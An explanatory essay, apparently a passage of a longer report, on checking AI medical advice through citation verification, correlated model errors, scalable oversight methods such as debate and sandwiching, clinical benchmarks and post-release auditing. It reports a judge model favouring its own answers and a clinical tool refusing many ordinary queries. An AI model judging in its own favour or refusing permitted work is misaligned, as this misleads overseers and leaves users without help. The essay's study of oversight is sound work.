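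The advisors available to these people are not always as reliable as the example assumes. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases manageable at home. The test used written cases, and the product may have improved since. But on those figures, the advisor's reassurance would be a poor reason to stay home with alarming symptoms.

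Following bad advice and rejecting good advice often have very different consequences, and a lay user can take this into account without judging the evidence. If an advisor warns the woman that numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine needs emergency care, she should go even if she doubts the rest of its advice. Those symptoms can mean that the disc is pressing on the nerves to her bladder, and the damage can be permanent. An unnecessary trip to the hospital would take up an evening. If the advisor recommends surgery, she has good reason to get a second opinion first, because she can usually wait for one.

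## Checking the advice with other models

Another AI system can do checks that most users skip, such as opening every cited source. But it was probably trained on much of the same text as the advisor, so it may make the same mistakes.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose an advisor tells the woman with the slipped disc that surgery relieves leg pain faster than medication, is safe, and rarely has to be repeated. An automated check of this answer would go through five steps:

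1. A model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. Here there are three: faster relief, safety and few repeat operations.
2. Software fetches the source cited for each claim. If the paper is behind a paywall, it may get only the abstract.
3. A model acting as judge reads each claim next to its source and decides whether the source supports it.
4. The system flags the unsupported claims or rewrites them to match the source. "Is safe" might become "caused serious complications in 2% of patients in this trial".
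5. A person looks at whatever the system could not settle, such as claims with no reachable source.

Each step can introduce errors. If the splitting model turns "faster relief in people with severe symptoms" into "faster relief", the judge may reject a claim the advisor never made. A rewrite can also make a sentence match a source that was the wrong one to cite.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that traces each claim in a medical answer to a passage and corrects the claims that fail. The system detected about half of the hallucinations (false statements the model had made up). That rate is useful for a check that takes little effort, but too low for a user to consider an answer verified because it passed.

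### What SourceCheckup found

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) reports the best-known measurement of whether the sources a model cites support its statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues asked seven models 800 medical questions and used their SourceCheckup pipeline to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

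Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If they were scattered at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵), yet more than half were. Some questions evidently produce much worse citations than others, so a few unsupported statements are a reason to distrust the rest of an answer.

When the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of doctors, it agreed with the doctors' consensus about 88% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article on an earlier version of the study, reports that the judge agreed with the consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

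A judge that is 88% accurate still produces many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose an answer contains 30 claims, three of them unsupported, and the judge is wrong 12% of the time in both directions. On average, it will flag about 2.6 of the three unsupported claims and 3.2 of the 27 supported ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. If nine claims were unsupported, about three-quarters of the flags would be right. As advisors get better at citing, the person who reviews the flags will spend more of their time on false alarms.

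The seven models are now old, and current products may cite more accurately. Judging also gets harder when the source is longer and the claim is about a whole body of evidence. In SciConBench, where both are true, a newer judge agreed with individual doctors on only about 70% of facts when measuring precision.

A claim flagged as unsupported may still be true, because the advisor may have cited the wrong paper for it. The flag means that the woman considering surgery has not yet seen evidence for the claim, so she has reason to ask for another source before rejecting it.

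### What a citation check misses

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do. Claim-by-claim checking answers the first two.

Suppose the advisor recommends an operation, citing one trial that found less leg pain six weeks after surgery and another that found the same at three months. It reports both correctly, so every factual sentence passes. If the advisor missed a third trial that followed patients for two years and found no difference, the judge has no sentence about that trial to test. The advisor could also cite all three trials but give too much weight to the two small, short ones. The judge can't confirm or refute the recommendation by checking any single source, because it depends on how the advisor weighed the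 trials against each other.

A second system can find some of the studies the advisor missed by searching for trials without seeing the advisor's list. The user or a model then compares the two lists. If the advisor found 12 trials, the second search found 10, and 8 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two searches found 14 different trials between them, so about one is still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but both will tend to find the same famous trials, so the real number missing is probably higher.

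Models are less reliable at judging whether a study is strong enough to justify the weight the advice gives it. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested frontier models on pairs of machine-learning research designs in which one version contained a planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two versions affected their judgement. Real studies may be harder to assess, because they can have several weaknesses at once and come with no clean copy for comparison. Clinical trials might be easier to assess because their designs are more standard than those of machine-learning experiments, but the *Tampered ML* results give little reason to let a model certify the quality of the evidence.

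### A second opinion from another model

A user can also ask a different model the whole question and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This tests how the first model found and weighed the research, as well as its citations, as long as the user doesn't show the second model the first one's answer.

Suppose two models each choose wrongly between surgery and waiting 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the second model is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of cases. The table shows how this affects a user who follows the models when they agree and otherwise follows the advice of a surgeon who is wrong 20% of the time.

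| How often the second model is wrong when the first is | Both wrong | Models disagree | Error rate when they agree | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 45% | 4.5% | 11% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 6% | 8% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

If the models share many of their errors, agreement between them lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 6.5%. That chance would fall to 1.2% if their errors were independent. The second opinion still helps, but probably far less than a user would expect.

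Shared errors make disagreement rarer, but it remains informative in every row. When two equally accurate models choose differently between two options, one of them must be wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. Any fallback that is right more than half the time in those cases will therefore improve the result.

This depends on the second model being about as good as the first. Suppose the advisor is wrong 5% of the time and a weaker model is independently wrong 20% of the time. Rejecting the advisor's answer whenever the two disagree would catch 80% of its errors but also discard 20% of its correct answers. The ratio of those rates is 4, well below the 12.7 needed when the fallback is wrong 40% of the time, and the final error rate would double to about 10%. Someone with access to a strong advisor should not reject its answer just because a free chatbot disagrees.

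### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. When two of the 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who picks the two best products may therefore get a pair whose errors are especially similar.

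These correlations distort the results when one model grades another. The judge tends to pass wrong answers that it would also have given and to mark down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a citation judge does. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is

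*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the total above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases, though independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together.

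The same correlation can be put in terms of the example. If two models share an error rate *e*, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

*e* + φ × (1 − *e*)

Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, which gives 59%, close to the 60% assumed above. The 59% is high partly because the task was hard. With the same correlation and a 10% error rate, it would be 45%, as in the middle row of the table. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous to people, which probably makes the error rate higher than it would be for plain factual claims.

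*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt's wording did not eliminate the shared errors.

The same pattern appears on professional questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

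*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 oncology items, and no model answered correctly on 42.1% of them. That share was 35.7% for items based on guidelines but 66.4% for items about individual colorectal cancer cases, which are closer to what a patient would ask. The best model got 34.2% of all items right, and adding the fourth through ninth models raised the share that at least one model could answer by only 7.2 percentage points.

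*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult real patient cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Eleven cases is a very small sample, and the benchmark concentrates on cases where models fail. Across the wider set, pairs of systems reached the same verdict 74.4% of the time, moderately more than the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent.

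Letting the models search does not necessarily help. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four panels of three models on clinical questions. On average, all three models in a panel gave the same wrong answer 5.9% of the time without retrieved documents and 6.5% of the time with them. Retrieval can create a shared error if every model reads the same misleading page.

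Asking for evidence against an answer may reveal more than asking for another answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small model each question eight times. On one set of medical exam questions, 100 of its 746 unanimous answers were wrong (13.4%), and checking for agreement could not have caught them. The researchers then had the system retrieve documents that challenged its answer and answer again. Across their tests, this changed 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones, so most errors remained but few correct answers were lost. A user can try this for free by asking the advisor to find the best evidence against its own recommendation.

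### Supervising a system that knows more than its user

The woman's difficulty in judging her advisor is an example of a wider problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters cannot tell good advice from advice that only sounds good, training will reward both. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

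Health advice was an early example. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how to get GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could. GPT-3 had learned from a great deal of medical text, but it was trained to continue text plausibly, so by default it might repeat what people commonly write about an illness instead of the best information it had learned.

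Cotra proposed testing solutions on tasks where a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts, a setup known as sandwiching. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help. The experts then score the answers, which shows how well the solution would have worked with no experts to consult. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between the model's performance under non-expert supervision and its performance under expert supervision.

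For example, suppose lay people choose the right treatment 50% of the time and doctors 90%. If lay people working with a model reach 80%, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap. But if the model alone also scores 80%, the people have added nothing, and we learn little about whether they could catch the model's mistakes.

In the first large test, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people talking with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked with the model for more than one turn. They suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they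 didn't. This strategy raises the score without anyone checking the model's answers, and it will stop working as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on three of every four questions. In the first study, talking with the model raised the accuracy of the 192 participants from about 56% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by always accepting its original answer.

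In the second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online after seeing the model's answer. They got about 74% right, again no better than following the model. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they treated confirming any detail as support for the conclusion. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model, but did no better than the others. Experts thought only about 40% of those suggestions were likely to help.

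Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer and scored 73% overall. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answer. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the argument for forming a view before reading the advice.

The models in both studies are old, so the scores matter less than the finding that even motivated people with time and internet access can fail to improve on an advisor that is wrong a quarter of the time.

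### Debate and AI-written critiques

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate to help the weaker party. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that a false argument would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could decide by following the debate without knowing the subject.

Debate has worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges had not read, and human judges reached 88% accuracy. A patient who has not read the trials is in a similar position, although a quotation from a story is much easier to interpret than one from a clinical trial.

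In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate by asking 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, and that side was wrong about half the time.

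| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single AI advisor | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Wrong arguments often persuaded judges when nobody rebutted them. When a single advisor argued for a false answer, only 49.3% of judges who had started out right stayed right. Debate reduced this harm, but 12% to 20% of judges who were right before a debate were wrong after it, depending on how confident they had been.

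A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. It included five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main experiment, reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy barely changed after talking with a single advisor (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

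The improvement is large, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not impressive, since guessing between the two options would give 50%. The published percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with a group that small, 53 is compatible with guessing. The debates seem to have corrected many false beliefs without making the judges reliable.

Group discussion could favor the wrong side. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. In panels with a mix of judges, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were wrong.

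Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged their COVID-19 debates about as accurately as people did (69.8%), and that its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it was told to take on a particular participant's background and beliefs. A company could therefore automate the judging, but it would have to test its chosen model on the kind of question being judged.

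The comparison with a single advisor also overstates the benefit of debate. In both studies, that advisor argued for an assigned answer that was false about half the time, so following it was no better than tossing a coin. A real advisor argues for its own answer, which is usually right far more often. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case by showing some participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Those participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the overall difference between the two groups of participants could be due to chance. As of 2025, the researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a modern frontier model that simply argued for its own answer.

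A simpler alternative is for a model to write a critique listing the faults in an answer, and for a person to decide which are real. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people given such critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. But models can also invent flaws, as McAleese and colleagues found with critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A patient could not recognize invented flaws in a critique of surgical advice as well as a programmer could in a critique of code.

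It is unclear whether any of these methods will keep up as advisors improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models write better critiques but also produce answers that are harder to criticize. It also describes a study that compared four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

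Debate also has the problem of shared errors. The COVID-19 study and the newer study each used two copies of one model as debaters. Two copies assigned to argue for surgery and for waiting will look for weaknesses in each other's case, which could well expose a misread trial or an exaggerated benefit. But if both searched the same databases in the same way and missed the two-year trial, neither can bring it up, and the woman will hear a thorough debate that leaves it out.

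## Testing before release and auditing in use

The checks described so far examine one answer at a time. Whether such a check is worth making depends partly on how often the advisor is wrong, which no single answer can show. Researchers estimate this error rate by testing the advisor on many questions, ideally before release. Auditors can then estimate it again from the answers people receive.

### What each kind of test measures

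| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The system picks the right option when the question supplies all the facts | How it copes with vague or incomplete questions |
| Rubric-scored conversations | Its replies make the points that physicians listed in advance | Whether the lists were right and complete |
| Real clinical queries | Clinicians rate its answers to actual questions highly | Which errors the raters overlooked |
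| Simulated patients | It gets the facts it needs from a model playing a patient | Whether real patients would respond the same way |
| Trials with users | People decide better with it than without it | Whether better decisions in a study lead to better health |
| Patient outcomes | Patients do better | Which part of the advice helped |

MedQA, the usual exam benchmark, consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. The system being tested writes the next reply, and another model grades it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. For the woman with the slipped disc, a reply might gain points for asking about numbness around the groin and lose points for recommending surgery outright.

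A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on another. In the Oxford trial, results with simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do with the same models. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a trial in which lay people judged how urgently someone needed care, before and after using a tool. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada, a symptom checker, but stayed at about 54% with an older version of ChatGPT. Few tests measure outcomes, and the Penda trial, which did, tested feedback on clinicians' notes rather than an evidence advisor.

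### General models ahead: the NYU Langone study

In June 2026, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that three general models outperformed two specialized clinical tools. The benchmark scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the physicians' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

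| System | MedQA | HealthBench | 100 real queries (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | over 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | over 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The team drew 500 questions from each benchmark. The real queries came from clinicians using NYU Langone's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

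The team added the real queries only after peer review. The first version relied on the two public benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the sole judge of the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the judge and one of the top systems. The reviewer also pointed out that the models might have trained on the public questions, and that nobody had checked for harmful advice. A further objection was that the team had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through APIs, which are direct software connections.

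The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. They added the 100 queries, which had never been public, and replaced the single judge with a panel of the three general models under test. The reviewer called the panel an improvement but thought some circularity remained, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the primary evidence.

The physicians' ratings are better evidence than the benchmark scores, but the raters agreed only slightly better than chance on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, most disagreements were by a single point, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall.

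OpenEvidence's weakest dimension was clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, much closer to Claude's 3.52. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. If the raters gave each refusal the minimum score, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.68, roughly as good as Gemini's. In that case, UpToDate's lower overall score would be due to its refusals rather than worse answers.

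The physicians found no significant difference in harmful content between systems, but 100 queries are too few to compare rates of rare errors. A system that gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers has a 37% chance of giving none in 100 queries.

### OpenEvidence ahead: Real-POCQi

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Its benchmark, Real-POCQi, has 620 questions that physicians submitted to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A separate group of 149 physicians, each judging questions in their own specialty, compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which systems had written them.

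The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, GPT-5.5 scored −21.1, and the other two were close to zero. OpenEvidence also led on clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

These figures measure preference, so they do not show how often any system was right. In comparisons of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians thought OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time. They rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%, but both answers may have been wrong in those cases. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, which is too short to check many sources. OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was on source quality (+38.8), even though the physicians in that analysis saw no citations and must have judged the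 sources from what the text said about them.

### Funding and alleged conflicts of interest

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and hospital required.

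Such a conflict could influence which questions a team uses or how it scores refusals. It is less likely to influence physicians who don't know which system wrote an answer, so the allegation alone is a weak reason to dismiss their ratings.

OpenEvidence had a larger and openly disclosed role in Real-POCQi. It supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and the 1.2% who completed the evaluation may not be typical. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng analyzed the data without knowing which system was which. However, one of them, Jena, also co-wrote the October JAMA study of OpenEvidence's use, whose authors included company employees. Physicians with and without OpenEvidence accounts both favored it on accuracy, but the preference was stronger among those with accounts (+33.8 versus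 +22.6).

Other companies also run such comparisons. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports 1,315 side-by-side evaluations in which physicians who had a preference favored Doximity's own product more than twice as often. In 67% of the evaluations, physicians thought the two clinical answers were nearly the same or one was only slightly better.

### What the two studies can support

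Each team took its real queries from a system similar to the winners. Clinicians may ask a hospital chatbot different questions than they ask OpenEvidence, and each system may be better suited to the questions it usually gets.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench questions and still got opposite results. In the NYU study, where AI judges applied fixed criteria, OpenEvidence trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points. In Feng and colleagues' study, where physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by a win difference of 14.1. The scoring method probably accounts for part of the reversal. Newer versions of the systems and the way the researchers accessed them may also have contributed.

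Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested several clinical products both by hand and through APIs. Every product they could compare did worse when tested by hand, though the tests were run at slightly different times, so updates could also explain the gap. The result still gives some support to the NYU reviewer's objection, because the NYU team used OpenEvidence's website and Feng and colleagues used its API.

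Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Combining their judgments did not help, since the resulting rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07). AI judges are therefore a poor way to decide between systems of similar quality.

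The NYU study supports the claim that physicians preferred general models' answers when the questions were ones clinicians had asked a general model. Real-POCQi supports the claim that specialists preferred OpenEvidence's answers when the questions were ones its own users had asked. Neither study gives the error rate that the woman's surgeon would need to decide when to second-guess an answer. A hospital choosing between products would learn more from a blinded comparison on its own clinicians' questions than from either study.

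### Harmful recommendations and harmful omissions

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, comes closer to measuring dangerous advice. Its 100 core cases are based on written questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions from harmful to necessary, for a total of 4,249 actions across the cases. A system makes an error of commission if it recommends a harmful action and an error of omission if it leaves out a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

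Wu and colleagues' main analysis covered 20 models and four clinical tools that search the literature. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from one another. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a tester who looked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of them.

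The researchers also scored a plan to do nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can only cause harm by omission, so each of those cases contained an action that was dangerous to leave out. If omissions caused four-fifths of the worst system's severe cases, that system missed a vital action in about 20% of all cases, or more than half of the cases that contained one.

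These rates probably overstate the danger to a specialist's patients and are closer to the danger for someone acting without a doctor. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might well provide without prompting, but a patient reading at home might not know that the follow-up was necessary.

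Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans. But the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

Testing for only one kind of error can also change which system looks safest. *IatroBench* (2026) found that most models caused little harm through what they said (commission), but the models ranked differently on harm from what they left out (omission). One possible reason is that developers penalize harmful statements in training and focus less on missing help. However, the researchers also predicted that models with more intense safety training would show a wider gap between what they know and what they share, and the results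 did not support this (correlation 0.10).

Physician ratings are expensive, so *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using juries of models to assess harm instead. Feng and colleagues' experience with a jury is a reason to check any such jury against physicians' ratings first. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, which found that 5% to 13% of four chatbots' answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe.

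### Triage tests of ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence

Triage advice is about how soon a person should seek care. Under-triage means advising them to go too late, and over-triage means advising them to go sooner than necessary. A refusal to give advice is neither, but it may still delay care.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. Jia, Omar and colleagues later gave OpenEvidence the same 960 prompts for *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (2026).

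| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% (33 of 64) | 12.5% |
| Nonurgent cases over-triaged | 64.8% (83 of 128) | 68.0% |
| Refusals, all prompts | – | 6.8% (65 of 960) |

OpenEvidence's over-triage rate excludes refusals, all of which occurred in less urgent cases that described only symptoms. It under-triaged 25% of emergencies when the prompt gave only symptoms, and none when the prompt also included test results or examination findings. A doctor usually has some of that information, but a patient at home usually does not.

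The 51.6% figure for ChatGPT Health comes from variations on two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses. The study therefore shows a serious failure on one or two conditions, but not that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

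Ramaswamy and colleagues told OpenAI's product to choose one of four urgency levels from a single message. OpenAI objected that people use the product in conversations, with follow-up questions, according to DHInsights. The researchers argued that the product was unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions real patients give.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the unmodified versions of the same emergencies to see how much the format matters. The models under-triaged in 17% of responses to the original prompt and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. When they had to answer that message with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

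Every free-text answer scored as under-triage (not urgent enough) recommended seeing a doctor the same day. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. That could be good advice if the patient can check for the sign, but a four-level score does not account for it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so they do not know how it would have done in another format.

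*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), a related test, reports 23 emergencies that chatbots under-triaged. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23, so stated confidence did not help identify these dangerous errors.

### Sampling answers in use

Pre-release tests are too small to find rare errors, and the questions people ask after release may differ from the test questions. A company or outside auditor can draw a random sample of real answers and have experts look for severe errors.

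Suppose reviewers find none in *n* independent answers. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 answers, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Clinicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues. At a million answers a day, that rate would mean 1,000 severe errors daily. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the audit cannot rule out 1,000.

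To lower the limit to ten severe errors a day, reviewers would have to check 300,000 answers and find no severe errors. At two minutes per answer, this would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one doctor. Two minutes is also too short to find a trial that an answer left out. If reviewers notice only half of the severe errors, the limit after finding none in 3,000 answers doubles to 0.2%.

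A low upper limit on the overall rate of severe errors can hide a high rate in a small group of questions. If 1% of questions concern drugs in pregnancy, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. Even if none of those 30 answers has a severe error, the true rate for such questions could still be nearly 10%. An auditor should sample more of the questions where mistakes do the most damage and report those results separately.

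The formula also assumes that answers are independent, which is true of a random sample of a day's answers but not of a test set with many versions of a few cases. Wu and colleagues made ten variants of each NOHARM case, and errors tended to recur across versions of the same case (intraclass correlation 0.5 to 0.85). By a standard correction, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. The lack of independence is even clearer in the 64 emergency responses from ChatGPT Health, which cover two conditions.

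### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal errors too rare for a sample to catch, because any user can report them. If an advisor makes 100 severe errors in a million answers a day, a sample of 3,000 of those answers has a 74% chance of containing none. If users report one in 50 of those errors, the company will receive about two reports a day.

Reports cannot show how common an error is, because most people never file one. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Errors in advice may be even harder to notice than drug reactions. A pharmacist will probably recognize a dose that is ten times too high, but patients rarely find out whether advice about surgery was right. Reports could also increase only because the product has more users.

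A useful error report contains the question, the full answer with its sources, the date, the system version, and what happened to the patient. The company can then search its stored answers for the same mistake. For example, a surgeon might report that the advisor failed to mention stopping a blood thinner before back surgery. Reviewers could then check a random sample of answers about that operation to estimate how often the advisor leaves out the warning.

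### Why an updated model restarts the count

The limit of 0.1% applies only if all 3,000 answers came from a system with the same error rate. If the company replaces the model after 1,500 answers, the other 1,500 support a limit of only 0.2% for the new version. An auditor who reviews 100 answers a day needs a month to reach 3,000, and has to start over every month if the product changes that often. An update may well make the advisor safer, but auditors need answers from the new version to confirm it.

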